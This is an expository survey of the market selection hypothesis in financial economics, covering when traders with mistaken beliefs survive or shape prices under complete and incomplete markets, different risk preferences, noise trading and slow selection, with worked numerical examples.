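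Low risk aversion can be a disadvantage. If total consumption shrinks in the long run, the middle term of Yan's index changes sign, which gives more risk-averse investors the advantage. Muraviev finds another reversal among investors who compare their own consumption with a standard of living based on the economy's past. For these investors, relative risk aversion, γ, enters the index as γ + (1 − γ)b, where b measures how strongly they make the comparison. When b is 1.5, an investor with a γ of 3 has an effective value of 0, while one with a γ of 2 has an effective value of 0.5. The more risk-averse investor then survives in a growing economy, because she has to bet heavily on good times to keep up with the rising standard.

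### When risk aversion rises with consumption

In Yan's model, investors with incorrect beliefs can survive only if investors' preferences differ. If all investors have the same ρ and γ, the first two terms of the index are equal and the most accurate investor wins. In *Market Selection*, Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2009) ask whether the more accurate trader still wins when two traders have the same preferences but their relative risk aversion can change with their consumption.

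They find that, as long as the two traders' beliefs remain meaningfully different, the less accurate trader vanishes if total consumption stays between fixed positive limits or if relative risk aversion has an upper limit. If neither limit holds, she may survive. As evidence accumulates, the ratio of the probabilities that the two traders gave to past events becomes more extreme, and the efficiency condition requires the ratio of their marginal utilities to keep pace. How far apart this pushes their consumption depends on how sharply marginal utility changes with consumption.

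Suppose again that A has a true probability of 0.7, and that one trader believes this while the other believes 0.6. After 1,000 periods, the accurate trader will typically have assigned the actual sequence of events about 2.4 billion times the probability that the other did. If both traders have logarithmic utility and start out equal, the accurate one will then consume about 2.4 billion times as much as the other, regardless of how much they consume in total.

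Suppose instead that, above a low level of consumption, each extra unit divides a trader's marginal utility by about 2.7 (the number e). Her relative risk aversion then rises in proportion to her consumption. With the same evidence, the accurate trader consumes only 21.6 units more than her rival. If total consumption is 30 units, the accurate trader consumes 25.8 and her rival 4.2. If the economy has grown to 10,000 units, each consumes almost exactly half. The gap keeps widening by about 0.0216 units a period, but in an economy that grows by a steady percentage it becomes a negligible fraction of the total. Kogan and colleagues give a similar example in which the less accurate trader's share approaches one half.

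Their general condition compares the same two quantities. If the less accurate trader consumed 1 per cent of the total and the other trader 99 per cent, her marginal utility would be some multiple of the other's. She cannot keep even 1 per cent if the evidence against her beliefs eventually exceeds that multiple by a wide enough margin. If the same is true for every share, however small, she vanishes.

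The example with 10,000 units requires extreme relative risk aversion, about 5,000 for each trader. Kogan and colleagues show that a much milder increase in risk aversion can let the less accurate trader survive. In one family of utility functions, relative risk aversion at consumption x is (1 + x) raised to the power a. If the economy grows at a steady average percentage rate and a trader's forecasts have a constant bias, she vanishes when a is zero or negative but survives when a is above zero and at most one. With a equal to 0.1, relative risk aversion rises only from about 1 at very low consumption to about 4 at a million units.

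Many models of market selection, including Yan's, assume that relative risk aversion is constant (a = 0). Kogan and colleagues call this a knife-edge case because even a slight upward trend in risk aversion can change who survives. Results that rely on this assumption are therefore weak evidence for the market selection hypothesis in a growing economy.

### Overconfident and underconfident traders

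Even when investors have identical preferences and the most accurate forecaster wins, it may be hard to tell who that is. Muraviev considers an economy whose average growth rate drifts over time and that no one observes directly. Investors estimate this rate from total output and a public signal, which is correlated with the shocks that move the rate. Overconfident investors overestimate this correlation, and underconfident investors underestimate it. Apart from this error, they all use the evidence correctly.

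If all investors are overconfident, or all are underconfident, the one whose estimate of the correlation is closest to the truth survives. Distance from the truth alone does not determine whether an overconfident investor outlasts an underconfident one. In Muraviev's numerical example, the true correlation is 0.5. An investor who believes it is zero, and so treats the signal as pure noise, outlasts anyone who believes it is above 8/9. She therefore outlasts an investor who believes it is 0.9, although her error is 0.5 and her rival's is 0.4. Even an investor who believes the correlation is −0.1, and so reads the signal backwards, outlasts one who believes it is 0.95. An investor who believes it is below −0.2 loses to every overconfident one.

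Muraviev calls this result very surprising, but it follows from how investors combine the two sources of evidence. An investor who thinks the signal is almost perfect gives little weight to the output figures, so she is slow to notice when the signal misleads her. An investor who ignores the signal has to rely on output, so she keeps correcting her estimate. The survivor is still the investor whose estimates of the growth rate have the smallest average squared error, but she may be more wrong than her rival about how informative the signal is.

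## Mistaken beliefs that make agents save more or take better-paid risks

A mistaken belief costs a trader money on bad bets, but it can also lead her to save more or hold more of an asset that pays well for its risk. If she gains more from this than she loses on the bets, she gets richer than traders who know the truth. Blume and Easley's theorem rules this out for equally patient traders in a complete market with bounded consumption. It can happen when traders cannot bet on everything they disagree about, or when their preferences differ from ordinary expected utility.

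### Saving too much when a contract is missing

Blume and Easley proved the theorem in a 2006 paper that also gives two counterexamples for incomplete markets. In one, an over-optimistic trader saves too much and comes to dominate. A simple farming economy has the same mechanism.

Two farmers can carry wealth into the next year only by sowing grain. A bushel of seed yields 1.5 bushels in a good year and 0.8 in a bad one, and the two kinds of year are equally likely. One farmer knows this, while the other believes that 60 per cent of years are good. Both have a discount factor β of 0.9 and a relative risk aversion γ of 0.5. If R is the yield per bushel, the best fraction of her grain for a farmer to sow is

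(β × E[R^(1−γ)])^(1/γ),

where E is the average according to her own beliefs. This comes to 90.9 per cent for the accurate farmer and 96.7 per cent for the optimist.

Both farmers get the same yield on what they sow, so the weather never changes the ratio of their wealth. The optimist saves more, which raises her wealth relative to her rival's by about 6.3 per cent every year. If they start equal, she has about 460 times as much grain after 100 years. She is still making a mistake, because she would eat more now if she knew the true odds.

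The missing asset is a contract that pays when the harvest is bad. The accurate farmer would buy it from the optimist, who would think the price generous. This contract would complete the market, and the optimist's consumption would then fall relative to the accurate farmer's by about 4 per cent a year on average. Without it, the accurate farmer cannot profit from knowing that bad years are more common than the optimist thinks.

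The farmers' preferences determine which errors help one outgrow the other. If both had logarithmic utility, both would sow 90 per cent whatever they believed, and neither would outgrow the other. If their relative risk aversion were 2, the optimist would eat more today because she expected good harvests, and would sow less than the accurate farmer (90.0 per cent against 92.9). A pessimist who believed that only 40 per cent of years are good would sow 95.7 per cent and outgrow them both.

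### Errors that the market never tests

Other mistaken beliefs survive in incomplete markets because they make no difference to what a trader buys. *Belief Heterogeneity and Survival in Incomplete Markets* (Coury and Sciubba, 2009) shows how common such beliefs are by counting equations. A trader's choices depend on her beliefs only through the value she places on each available asset. If there are three possible events and three independent assets, the asset prices and her consumption determine her three probabilities. With only two assets, many sets of probabilities lead to the same trades.

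Suppose a bond always pays 1, and a share pays 2 in a boom, 1 in a normal year and 0 in a slump. The true probabilities are 25, 50 and 25 per cent, but a trader whose consumption will be the same in all three cases believes they are 40, 20 and 40 per cent. Like an accurate trader, she expects the share to pay 1 on average, so she values both assets correctly and makes the same trades. Her error therefore costs her nothing. If there were also a contract on normal years and both traders had logarithmic utility, the ratio of her wealth to the accurate trader's would fall to a hundredth of its starting value in about 21 periods at the average rate. Coury and Sciubba prove that when markets stay incomplete, there are always some beliefs that never approach the truth but still allow a trader to survive.

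That error doesn't affect prices either, so one might call it harmless. But Coury and Sciubba also construct economies in which a surviving trader's error does change prices, even though she is less patient than an accurate rival. A numerical case shows how. Two traders with logarithmic utility receive the same income, 2 in a good year and 1 in a bad year, and the two kinds of year are equally likely. The only asset is a bond that pays 1 next year. Each trader values it at

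her discount factor × her current income × the average of 1/(next year's income).

The accurate trader has a discount factor of 0.96 and believes that half of years are bad. Her average of 1/2 and 1 is therefore 0.75, and she values the bond at 0.72 times her current income. The other trader has a discount factor of 0.90 but believes that 60 per cent of years are bad. Her average is 0.8, so she also values the bond at 0.72 times her income. Because they always agree on the price, they never trade, and each lives off her own income. In a complete market the mistaken trader would vanish, since she is both less patient and less accurate. Here she survives, and her pessimism keeps the price of the bond higher. If she learned the truth, she would value the bond at 0.675 times her income and try to borrow, and the price would fall.

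This case depends on identical incomes and an error that exactly offsets the trader's impatience. Coury and Sciubba acknowledge that their construction relies on nobody trading, so it shows that such survival is possible, not that it is typical.

When people do trade, accurate traders can fare badly in incomplete markets. Beker and Chattopadhyay (2009), in *Consumption Dynamics in General Equilibrium*, give an example in which a trader with correct beliefs and slightly more patience than her rival ends up consuming nothing, with probability one. They also prove a general result for economies with two traders and one good whose markets remain effectively incomplete. If one trader's consumption eventually stays above some positive level, the other's goes to zero. According to Coury and Sciubba, this can happen even if both traders have the same patience and the same correct beliefs. The result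 does not apply to Coury and Sciubba's own no-trade example, which does not meet one of its conditions. In such a market, whether a trader survives is weak evidence of whether she is accurate.

With a small change to the bond example, an accurate trader can lose wealth through trades she rightly considers good. Suppose the pessimist is as patient as the accurate trader, with a discount factor of 0.96. The pessimist now values the bond at 0.768 times her income, more than the accurate trader does, so the accurate trader sells bonds to her, which amounts to borrowing cheaply. The accurate trader spends the money and has to repay it the next year, so her wealth moves to the pessimist. If they could trade contracts on good and bad years, the accurate trader could sell the pessimist overpriced insurance against bad years and come out ahead on average.

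Cogley, Sargent and Tsyrennikov (2013), in *Wealth Dynamics in a Bond Economy with Heterogeneous Beliefs*, find a similar reversal in an economy where one type of agent knows the process that generates incomes and the other is still learning it by Bayes' rule. The learner loses wealth to the informed type if markets are complete, but gains wealth from it when some Arrow securities are missing.

### Noise traders

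Mistaken traders can also earn more by taking risks others avoid, including risks they create themselves. De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann (1990), in *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets*, studied a market with two assets that pay the same certain dividend. People can always exchange one for goods at a fixed rate. The other is a share in limited supply, so its price depends on demand. Some investors are noise traders, who misjudge the share's price next period by an amount that changes unpredictably. The rest know the true distribution of prices. Everyone buys when young and sells when old.

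An accurate investor can see that the share is cheap, since it pays exactly what the safe asset pays. She still doesn't buy enough to correct the price, because she has to sell the share in the next period, when the noise traders may be even gloomier. This risk comes entirely from changes in the noise traders' mood.

Let n be the fraction of investors who are noise traders, and e the amount by which they overestimate next period's price. Let R be the extra return over the safe asset that would make everyone willing to hold one share each if e were zero. R is proportional to the variance of the price, so it is larger when the noise traders' mood is more changeable. A noise trader then holds e/R more shares than an accurate investor, and each share earns R − ne more than the safe asset on average. Her extra profit is the product of the two:

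e − ne²/R.

Suppose half of the investors are noise traders, R is 4 cents, and e has an average of 2 cents and a standard deviation of 2 cents. When e is at its average, a noise trader holds half a share more than an accurate investor, and each share earns an extra 3 cents, so she makes 1.5 cents more. Over time, her average advantage is only 1 cent, because she holds the most shares when they are most expensive. If the noise traders were right on average, this bad timing would make them earn half a cent less than the accurate investors. They would also earn less if they overestimated by more than about 7.5 cents on average, because their buying would raise the price and remove too much of the reward.

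Friedman's remark that destabilizing speculators lose money accounts for their losses from bad timing but not for the return they earn by bearing risk. Noise traders in this model move the price away from the value of the dividends, yet they can earn higher average returns than the investors who try to correct the price. Judged by the true probabilities, however, they would be better off holding the accurate investors' portfolio, which has less risk.

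A higher average return also doesn't guarantee faster growth of wealth. Kelly's gambler, for example, bets everything and is ruined. In the 1990 model, each generation starts afresh, so wealth does not build up. *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets* (1991), by the same four economists, examines long-run growth when noise traders underestimate the variance of returns and so take too much risk.

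Suppose shares earn 6 percentage points a year more than a safe asset, with a standard deviation of 20 points. If an investor keeps a fraction w of her wealth in shares, her wealth grows in the long run at about 6w − 2w² points a year above the safe rate, before spending. The table compares three investors with a relative risk aversion of 3.

| Belief about variance | Fraction in shares | Average extra return | Extra long-run growth |
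| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 0.5 | 3 points | 2.5 points |
| Half the true value | 1.0 | 6 points | 4.0 points |
| A sixth of the true value | 3.0 | 18 points | 0 points |

The investor with accurate beliefs is cautious and holds less than the growth-maximizing fraction of 1.5. A moderate error moves an investor closer to that fraction, but a larger error moves her well past it, so she has the highest average return and the lowest growth.

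These calculations and the 1991 model treat returns as given. If noise traders grew richer, their demand would push up share prices and reduce the reward for holding shares. Borovička (2013), in *Survival and long-run dynamics with heterogeneous beliefs under recursive preferences*, notes that later models with ordinary preferences, where trade sets prices and people choose how much to save, removed much of the support for the idea that noise traders survive. Noise traders move prices in the 1990 model and accumulate wealth in the 1991 model, but they don't do both in either model.

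### When risk aversion does not decide saving

Borovička fills this gap with a model of a complete market in which mistaken traders both accumulate wealth and affect prices. They can survive because he gives traders recursive preferences, which economists use widely in models of asset prices. These preferences separate dislike of risk from reluctance to shift consumption over time, which ordinary expected utility ties together. Relative risk aversion γ describes only the attitude to risk, while the elasticity of intertemporal substitution ψ measures how readily a person postpones consumption when the return on saving rises. Ordinary expected utility with constant relative risk aversion is the special case in which ψ equals 1/γ.

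In Borovička's model, two traders have identical preferences but disagree about the economy's average growth rate, and neither ever changes her mind. To find out whether a trader can be driven out, he considers the case where her rival owns nearly everything, so the rival's beliefs set the prices. He then checks whether the small trader's wealth grows faster or slower than her rival's.

Let σ be the standard deviation of yearly growth, and d the small trader's error about average growth, divided by σ. If her rival is accurate, the formula in QuantEcon's *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences*, a set of lecture notes on the model, says that her wealth grows faster than her rival's by

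dσ − (d/γ)(σ + d/(2γ)) + (ψ − 1)(dσ + d²/(2γ)).

The first term is the extra return an optimist earns for holding more of the risky asset. The second is the reduction in long-run growth from holding a volatile portfolio. The third is the effect on saving. A trader who disagrees with market prices usually expects a high return because she thinks she has found bargains. This makes her save more if ψ is above 1 and less if it is below 1.

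The table applies the formula to an optimist who overestimates growth by half a percentage point when σ is 2 per cent, so d is 0.25. The effects are in percentage points a year.

| γ | ψ | Risk reward | Volatility | Saving | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.2 | +0.500 | −0.225 | −0.900 | −0.625 |
| 5 | 0.5 | +0.500 | −0.225 | −0.563 | −0.288 |
| 5 | 1.5 | +0.500 | −0.225 | +0.563 | +0.838 |
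| 1 | 1.5 | +0.500 | −3.625 | +1.813 | −1.312 |

The top row shows ordinary expected utility, where the optimist vanishes because her low saving outweighs the reward for risk. With the same risk aversion and a ψ of 1.5, she saves enough to recover whenever she becomes poor. Borovička says such a trader can "outsave" her extinction. In the bottom row, she cares so little about risk that she borrows to invest 13.5 times her wealth, compared with 3.5 times when γ is 5. Her extra saving cannot make up for the volatility.

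The same effect helps an accurate trader when the optimist owns nearly everything, because the accurate trader then sees bargains too. QuantEcon works out the result for every level of risk aversion when ψ is about 1.5 and d is 0.25:

| γ | Long-run result |
| --- | --- |
| Below 0.39 | Either trader may dominate, depending on early luck |
| 0.39 to 1.47 | The accurate trader dominates |
| 1.47 to 10.7 | Both survive |
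| Above 10.7 | The optimist dominates |

When risk aversion is very high, the two traders hold similar portfolios, so the optimist loses little on bad bets. The reward for risk is also large, and she still holds more of the risky asset.

More generally, QuantEcon shows that both traders can survive only if ψ is greater than 1/γ. A ψ above 1 is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. If ψ is greater than 1 + 1/γ (1.2 when γ is 5), a trader can coexist with an accurate one however large her error is. A larger error makes market prices look more wrong to her, so she expects a higher return and saves more.

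Optimists have an advantage over pessimists because they collect the reward for taking risk, which pessimists give up. QuantEcon compared the two over a range of preferences, with γ up to 6 and 1/ψ up to 2. An optimist with a d of 0.2 coexists with an accurate trader in 49 per cent of that range, while a pessimist with a d of −0.25 does so in only 17 per cent. The same optimist dominates in less than 1 per cent of the range, but a milder one with a d of 0.1 dominates in 17 per cent. These percentages depend on the range chosen, so they are not probabilities that a real market would behave this way.

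Borovička argues that the recursive preferences that allow coexistence are realistic, since much asset-pricing research assumes them. But economists adopted these preferences largely because they help models match observed returns, and that is weaker support than direct evidence on how people save. Still, his result shows that the case for market selection in complete markets depends partly on the convenient assumption of ordinary expected utility. Under that assumption, anything that makes a trader bet more cautiously also makes her less willing to postpone consumption, and the two effects offset each other.

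### Whether to let people bet on their disagreements

If mistaken traders survive because some contracts don't exist, creating those contracts would let accurate traders drive them out. Prices might become more accurate, but the mistaken traders would end up poor. Economists usually favour complete markets because trade in them leads to an efficient allocation. In making that argument, they measure each person's welfare by her own beliefs, including the mistaken ones.

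Blume, Cogley and colleagues (2015), in *A Case for Incomplete Markets*, reject this measure. They accept that nobody should overrule a person's attitude to risk or her impatience, but they treat beliefs differently, because mistaken beliefs lead her to make choices she would herself regard as wrong if she knew the truth. Philippe Mongin called the underlying problem "spurious unanimity". In Blume and colleagues' illustration, a town votes unanimously to renovate its pedestrian mall. Half the residents want crowds of tourists and expect the renovation to bring them. The other half want a more pleasant centre and expect no extra visitors. These expectations conflict, so half the town is bound to be disappointed.

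Speculative trade has the same structure, since both sides expect to win. Blume and colleagues prove that if two people disagree and both consume something, an outcome that is efficient by their own beliefs is inefficient by the true probabilities, whatever those are. When people are equally patient, an outcome that is efficient by the true probabilities keeps everyone's consumption permanently above some positive level and includes no bets on events that don't affect anyone's income. Complete markets among people who permanently disagree produce outcomes that violate both conditions.

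Regulation is difficult because the regulator does not know the true probabilities either. Blume and colleagues give an example with two traders who have logarithmic utility. The first believes an event has a 60 per cent chance of happening, and the second believes it has a 40 per cent chance. Under free trade, each consumes 0.6 units if the outcome she thinks more likely occurs and 0.4 if it does not. Giving each trader 0.5 units in either case would raise both traders' expected utility under the true probabilities only if the event's true chance is between about 45 and 55 per cent. If the true chance is 60 per cent, the first trader is right and the even split takes away her expected gain from trade.

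Economists have proposed stricter tests of whether a change is an improvement that do not require knowing the truth. Brunnermeier and colleagues would count a change as an improvement only if it helps under every weighted average of the beliefs people hold. This test leaves most choices unranked. Gilboa and colleagues would require that the people affected prefer the change given their own beliefs, and that they would all gain under at least one shared belief. Their test rules out pure bets, but its rankings can be inconsistent, because it may rank one outcome above a second and the second above a third without ranking the first above the third.

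Blume and colleagues find none of these tests compelling. They instead simulate economies with restrictions such as borrowing limits and transaction costs, and look for the true probabilities under which each restriction would help. They report that some restrictions do better than complete markets over much of the range of probabilities they examine. If a restriction helps over a large range in a realistic model, they argue, there is a strong initial case for it.

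Restrictions also have drawbacks, which must be weighed against this argument. The economist Darrell Duffie points out that limits on speculation can make it harder to hedge risks, find someone to trade with and use information. Incomplete markets do not reliably protect people from ruin either, as Beker and Chattopadhyay's accurate trader shows, and they can let mistaken traders have a lasting effect on prices. The case for a ban is therefore strongest for contracts on events that affect nobody's income, since nobody needs them as insurance, but few contracts are like that. For example, the rain contract that lets two speculators bet against each other also insures a farmer's harvest.

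## Survival, price influence and the speed of selection

The market selection hypothesis is about prices, while most of the results so far are about wealth. In a market of Kelly bettors the difference hardly matters, because the price of an Arrow security is the wealth-weighted average of the traders' beliefs. A trader with 0.3 per cent of the wealth can therefore move a one-dollar contract by at most 0.3 cents, though she can have a much larger effect on other assets.

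### How a very poor trader can halve a share price

Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2004), in *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders*, begin with an economy that lasts one period. A share pays a dividend between 0 and 1, which is all there is to consume. The chance that the dividend falls below x is x², so very low dividends are rare. A bond always pays 1. If everyone has logarithmic utility and correct beliefs, the share costs half as much as the bond.

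Now suppose a second trader buys the right to 99.9 per cent of the dividend if it is below 0.001, which has a one-in-a-million chance, and to about 0.001 units otherwise. Her purchases cost only about 0.3 per cent of all the wealth in the economy, yet the share now costs a quarter as much as the bond. Kogan and colleagues show that the share's price stays near a quarter of the bond's even if her wealth is far smaller, as long as she concentrates on correspondingly rarer disasters.

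In the example, the trader's purchases are assumed, not derived from a belief. A trader with logarithmic utility and the same wealth would make the same purchases if she thought the disaster had about a one-in-three chance. The market's wealth-weighted probability of disaster then rises from one in a million to about one in a thousand. That is still small, but in a disaster the bond promises one unit when the entire economy produces less than a thousandth of a unit. The bond's disaster payment becomes worth as much as its payment in all other cases, so its price doubles relative to the share's. The example therefore requires an enormous error and a bond that the economy could honor only in tiny quantities.

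The paper's main model has a less contrived source of influence. Two traders each own half of a share that pays a single dividend after T years, and they consume only then. One knows the average growth rate of the dividend, and the other underestimates it by k. If both have logarithmic utility, the price of the share relative to a bond is

S = S* × (1 + z) / (1 + z × e^(k(T − t))).

S* is what the price would be if only the accurate trader were present, t is the current year and z is the pessimist's wealth divided by her rival's. The pessimist loses wealth, so z shrinks over time. But the formula multiplies z by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of years left. If z is 0.001, k is 5 percentage points and 200 years remain, that factor is about 22,000 and the share costs 1/23 of S*. The pessimist's few claims pay off if the economy stagnates for two centuries, and in that case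 each unit of consumption would be extremely valuable.

Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2003) work through a case with a 400-year horizon in an earlier draft of the same paper. The dividend grows by an average of 12 per cent a year, with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points, and the pessimist expects it to shrink by about 1 per cent a year. After 100 years the accurate trader almost certainly owns nearly everything, but over a wide range of outcomes the share's returns have a standard deviation of about 90 points a year instead of 18. The pessimist's influence ends in year 133, about a third of the way to the horizon.

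A trader with a smaller error influences prices for longer. If the pessimist underestimated growth by 1 point, her influence would last for 87 per cent of a very long horizon, but her wealth would take about 3,000 years to fall to a hundredth of her rival's. The result proves that, in a complete market where traders differ only in their beliefs, a trader can still influence prices after her share of wealth has become negligible. It is a poor explanation of actual share prices, because an error must be enormous to ruin its holder within a few generations.

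### Influence on short-dated claims

In the 2004 model, every asset pays off at the final date. Kogan and colleagues later studied economies where people consume continuously, and used a stricter test of influence: whether, long after trading began, a trader's beliefs still affect the prices of Arrow securities that pay off a fixed time ahead. By this test, the less accurate trader eventually has no influence if total consumption or relative risk aversion has an upper limit. Risk aversion is also limited in the 2004 model, but the two findings are compatible because prices of claims on the near future can become accurate while some long-lived assets stay mispriced.

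If neither limit holds, a trader's influence depends on how much her share of consumption changes, and she can have influence even as that share goes to zero. In the earlier example, each trader's marginal utility falls by a factor of about 2.7 with each extra unit of consumption. Suppose one trader knows that event A has a probability of 0.7 and the other believes it is 0.6. Each time A happens, 0.077 units of consumption pass from the mistaken trader to the accurate one, and each time it doesn't, 0.144 units pass back. These amounts don't depend on either trader's wealth, and they keep the price of A at about 0.652.

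After a million periods the accurate trader will typically consume about 21,600 units more than her rival. If total consumption has grown to 22,400 units, the mistaken trader consumes about 400, less than 2 per cent of it, yet the price of A is still 0.652. If the total stays only slightly above the gap between the two traders' consumption, the mistaken trader's share can go to zero without any change in the price. But after a million periods the accurate trader's relative risk aversion is about 22,000, far above what economists consider plausible.

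Survival does not guarantee influence either. In the previous section's bond-and-share example, a trader's error changed neither her trades nor the price. Blume and Easley report another case from Condie (2008), who studied traders who consider a set of possible probabilities and judge each portfolio by the probabilities in the set that are worst for it. If total output never varies and such a trader's own income is safe, she avoids every bet, keeps her income and leaves an accurate trader to set the prices. If total output does vary and the true probabilities lie well inside her set, she vanishes. She does not affect prices in the long run in either case.

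### Accurate prices without accurate survivors

Prices can also become accurate while the market ruins its accurate traders. Massari shows this with an urn that starts with one red and one white ball. In each period someone draws a ball, then returns it with another of the same colour. Skilled traders see what is in the urn before every draw, so their beliefs are always correct. Unskilled traders each hold a fixed belief about the chance of red, and together these beliefs cover every value from 0 to 1. All traders are equally patient and have a relative risk aversion below 1.

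Every unskilled trader is wrong, since the chance of red changes with each draw. But the average of the probabilities they gave to any sequence of draws equals the true probability of that sequence, so as a group they match the skilled traders exactly. With logarithmic utility, the two groups would therefore do equally well. With lower risk aversion, the unskilled traders gain by saving more, because each thinks she can buy at bargain prices.

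Suppose relative risk aversion is 0.5 and the two groups start with equal consumption, spread evenly over the unskilled beliefs. If half the draws are red, the skilled group consumes about 18 per cent as much as the unskilled group after 100 draws, and about 1.8 per cent after 10,000. Within the unskilled group, consumption concentrates around the trader whose fixed belief matches the fraction of red balls. She matched it by luck, and before the first draw her chance of doing so was zero. But as the urn fills, each new ball changes the fraction less, so the fraction settles down, and both her belief and the price of a contract on the next draw become almost exactly correct.

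The result needs a large variety of beliefs, low risk aversion and a process whose long-run frequency is random. If the urn's composition were fixed and some group with positive wealth knew it, that group would survive. Massari's calculations for finite markets make the result easier to understand. Suppose one of 100 possible frequencies is chosen at random. A hundred traders each believe in a different frequency, and another hundred know only that the choice was random. With a relative risk aversion of 0.5, the second group ends up with about 1 per cent of consumption. Its beliefs are more accurate before the choice is made, but it has to learn which frequency was chosen, while one trader in the first group believed in that frequency from the start.

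### Equally fit traders

Every trader whose survival index is below the highest vanishes in a bounded economy with complete markets. Traders who tie for the highest index need a separate analysis, and some of them vanish too. (The 2006 draft of *The Market Organism* states in one corollary that prices converge to the beliefs of the trader with the "minimal" index. This is a slip for "maximal", as Blume and Easley's theorem requires and their 2008 chapter states.)

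In one example, four events each have a true probability of 25 per cent. Four specialists each give 40 per cent to a favourite event and 20 per cent to each of the others, and all have a discount factor of 0.99. A fifth trader knows the true probabilities but is less patient, with a discount factor of about 0.942. All five have logarithmic utility. The fifth trader's accuracy exactly makes up for her impatience, so all five have the same index. If a specialist's favourite event has happened n more times than expected, the ratio of her wealth to the accurate trader's is 2ⁿ times its starting value.

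After 1,000 periods, the most frequent of the four events will typically have occurred about 16 times more than the expected 250, making one specialist about 65,000 times as rich as the accurate trader. The accurate trader holds a sizeable share only when all four events have happened almost equally often. With two or three possible events, the counts would keep returning to this balance, though with three the fraction of time they spent there would shrink toward zero. With four or more, the counts eventually stop returning, because random walks keep returning to their starting point in one or two dimensions but not in three.

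Blume and Easley prove that with more than three events, a trader whose beliefs lie strictly between those of her equally fit rivals vanishes. No single rival is fitter than she is, but at any time one of them is having a lucky run. Prices never settle, but move close to one rival's belief, then another's, and keep returning to each. In this example, they are near the true probabilities only when the rivals' wealth is roughly balanced, which eventually stops happening. The average price over a long period can also be wrong, because if all the survivors err in the same direction, so does every price between their beliefs.

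Exact ties are unlikely. They can leave an accurate trader in the middle only if traders differ in patience, as Blume and Easley's later chapter explains. But a near tie is hard to distinguish from an exact one for a long time. If the accurate trader's discount factor were 0.001 higher, she would eventually drive out all four specialists, but that advantage would take about 80,000 periods to outweigh the usual swings of luck against even one of them.

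Copying successful rivals can also ruin a trader. Massari (2017), in *Markets with heterogeneous beliefs*, studies a trader who always adopts the beliefs of the most successful investor. Suppose two traders bet on a fair coin, one believing that heads has a 40 per cent chance and the other 60 per cent, and a third copies whichever is ahead. She switches beliefs only after the lead has changed, so on the toss that changes it, she gives the outcome a 40 per cent chance while the new leader gives it 60 per cent. Her wealth therefore falls by a third relative to the new leader's. If she and the leader started with the same amount, she has 0.03 per cent of the leader's wealth after 20 changes of lead. Over 10,000 tosses, the lead changes about 40 times on average.

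Comparing the traders in pairs would miss this, because each of her rivals repeatedly becomes poorer than she is. Massari's test compares her with the whole market. If traders are equally patient, one of them vanishes exactly when her beliefs become infinitely less accurate than those of a Bayesian who started with some confidence in every trader's beliefs. He also shows that adding a new trader can reverse which of two losing traders loses faster.

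Copying the market price is safer than copying the leader. A trader with logarithmic utility who copies the price keeps a constant share of the wealth. She ends up with all of it if every trader is more risk averse than logarithmic utility implies, total output is constant, and the lead among the other traders keeps changing. Traders this cautious spend more now when they think they see bargains, while the copier sees none and keeps saving. Her success does not make the price more accurate, because she adds no information of her own.

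### Why small errors last so long

Selection can take centuries even where it works perfectly. Yan's calibrations in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* led him to call the process "excessively slow" among investors with identical preferences. The table uses his survival index to show how many years it takes, at the average rate, for a mistaken investor's consumption to halve relative to an accurate investor's. Both investors have logarithmic utility, and each column uses a different standard deviation of yearly growth.

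| Error about average growth | Standard deviation of 4 points | Standard deviation of 20 points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 points | 89 years | 2,200 years |
| 1 point | 22 years | 550 years |
| 2 points | 6 years | 140 years |

The variability in the first column is close to that of consumption in the earlier examples, and the variability in the second is closer to that of share prices. If both investors had a relative risk aversion of 3, every time in the table would triple. Luck also adds delay. In the top left case, if the two investors start with equal wealth, the mistaken one still has about a 28 per cent chance of being richer after 89 years.

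Halving the error quadruples the time because the error affects a trader's losses twice. It determines how much she bets against an accurate trader, and also how much she loses on average per dollar bet. Her losses are the product of the two. For an event with true probability q and a belief p close to it, the relative entropy is roughly

(p − q)² / (2q(1 − q)).

When q is 0.7 and p is 0.65, this gives 0.0060, while the exact value is 0.0056. Massari uses a general version of the formula, half the squared error times the Fisher information, which measures how much each observation reveals about the unknown probability.

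Among Kelly bettors with equal patience and equal starting wealth, the accurate trader becomes a hundred times as rich as her rival exactly when the evidence favours her belief by a hundred to one. The market therefore cannot remove an error before a statistician with the same data could detect it, and the errors that survive for centuries are ones that a century of data would hardly reveal.

Blume and Easley think learning from others matters less in large securities markets, partly because people trade there so often. In a small housing market, opinions may spread faster than houses change hands. But frequent trading speeds up selection only if the additional trades are new tests of the traders' beliefs. Daily bets on rain, for example, test a forecaster 365 times a year. A year of minute-by-minute share prices provides a lot of information about the share's volatility, but almost no more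 about its average growth than the first and last prices do.

Slow removal of an error harms the market less than the number of years suggests, because a small error lasts longer but does less harm in each period. The Kelly market's total log loss can exceed an accurate trader's by only a limited amount, and this limit is the same whatever the size of the error. The limit holds only if nobody brings the error back.

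### New arrivals with old mistakes

A few lucky winners cannot keep a fixed population of mistaken traders in the market. De Long and colleagues suggested in 1991 that they could, because individual bad luck averages out over a large group. Blume and Easley reply that this argument works only with infinitely many traders. Suppose 1,000 people each bet repeatedly on heads with their own coin, which lands heads 60 per cent of the time, and a winning bet returns twice the stake. They have logarithmic utility, believe the chance of heads is 80 per cent and spend nothing between rounds, so each stakes 60 per cent of their wealth every time. Their expected wealth grows by 12 per cent a round. But after 1,000 rounds even the luckiest, with about 650 heads, will typically have less than a millionth of her original money. Expected wealth is high only because it includes fortunes so improbable that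 nobody in the group is likely to have one.

New arrivals change this. Suppose that each year 3 per cent of everyone's wealth passes to new investors, as it might through inheritance, and that half of it goes to people with the same mistaken belief. Let x be the share of wealth that mistaken investors hold, and I the relative entropy of their belief per year. Leaving luck aside, x settles where the inflow from new arrivals balances the loss from selection:

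0.03 × (0.5 − x) = I × x × (1 − x).

With logarithmic utility and a standard deviation of yearly growth of 4 points, this gives the following results.

| Error about average growth | Mistaken investors' share of wealth | Error in the wealth-weighted average belief |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 points | 44 per cent | 0.22 points |
| 1 point | 29 per cent | 0.29 points |
| 2 points | 11 per cent | 0.21 points |
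| 4 points | 3 per cent | 0.12 points |

Selection has little effect on the smallest error in the table, but it keeps investors with the largest error almost without money. The 1-point error distorts the market's average belief most because it is large enough to affect that average but small enough to persist. All of these figures would be lower if new investors held correct beliefs, or lost them less often than their parents did.

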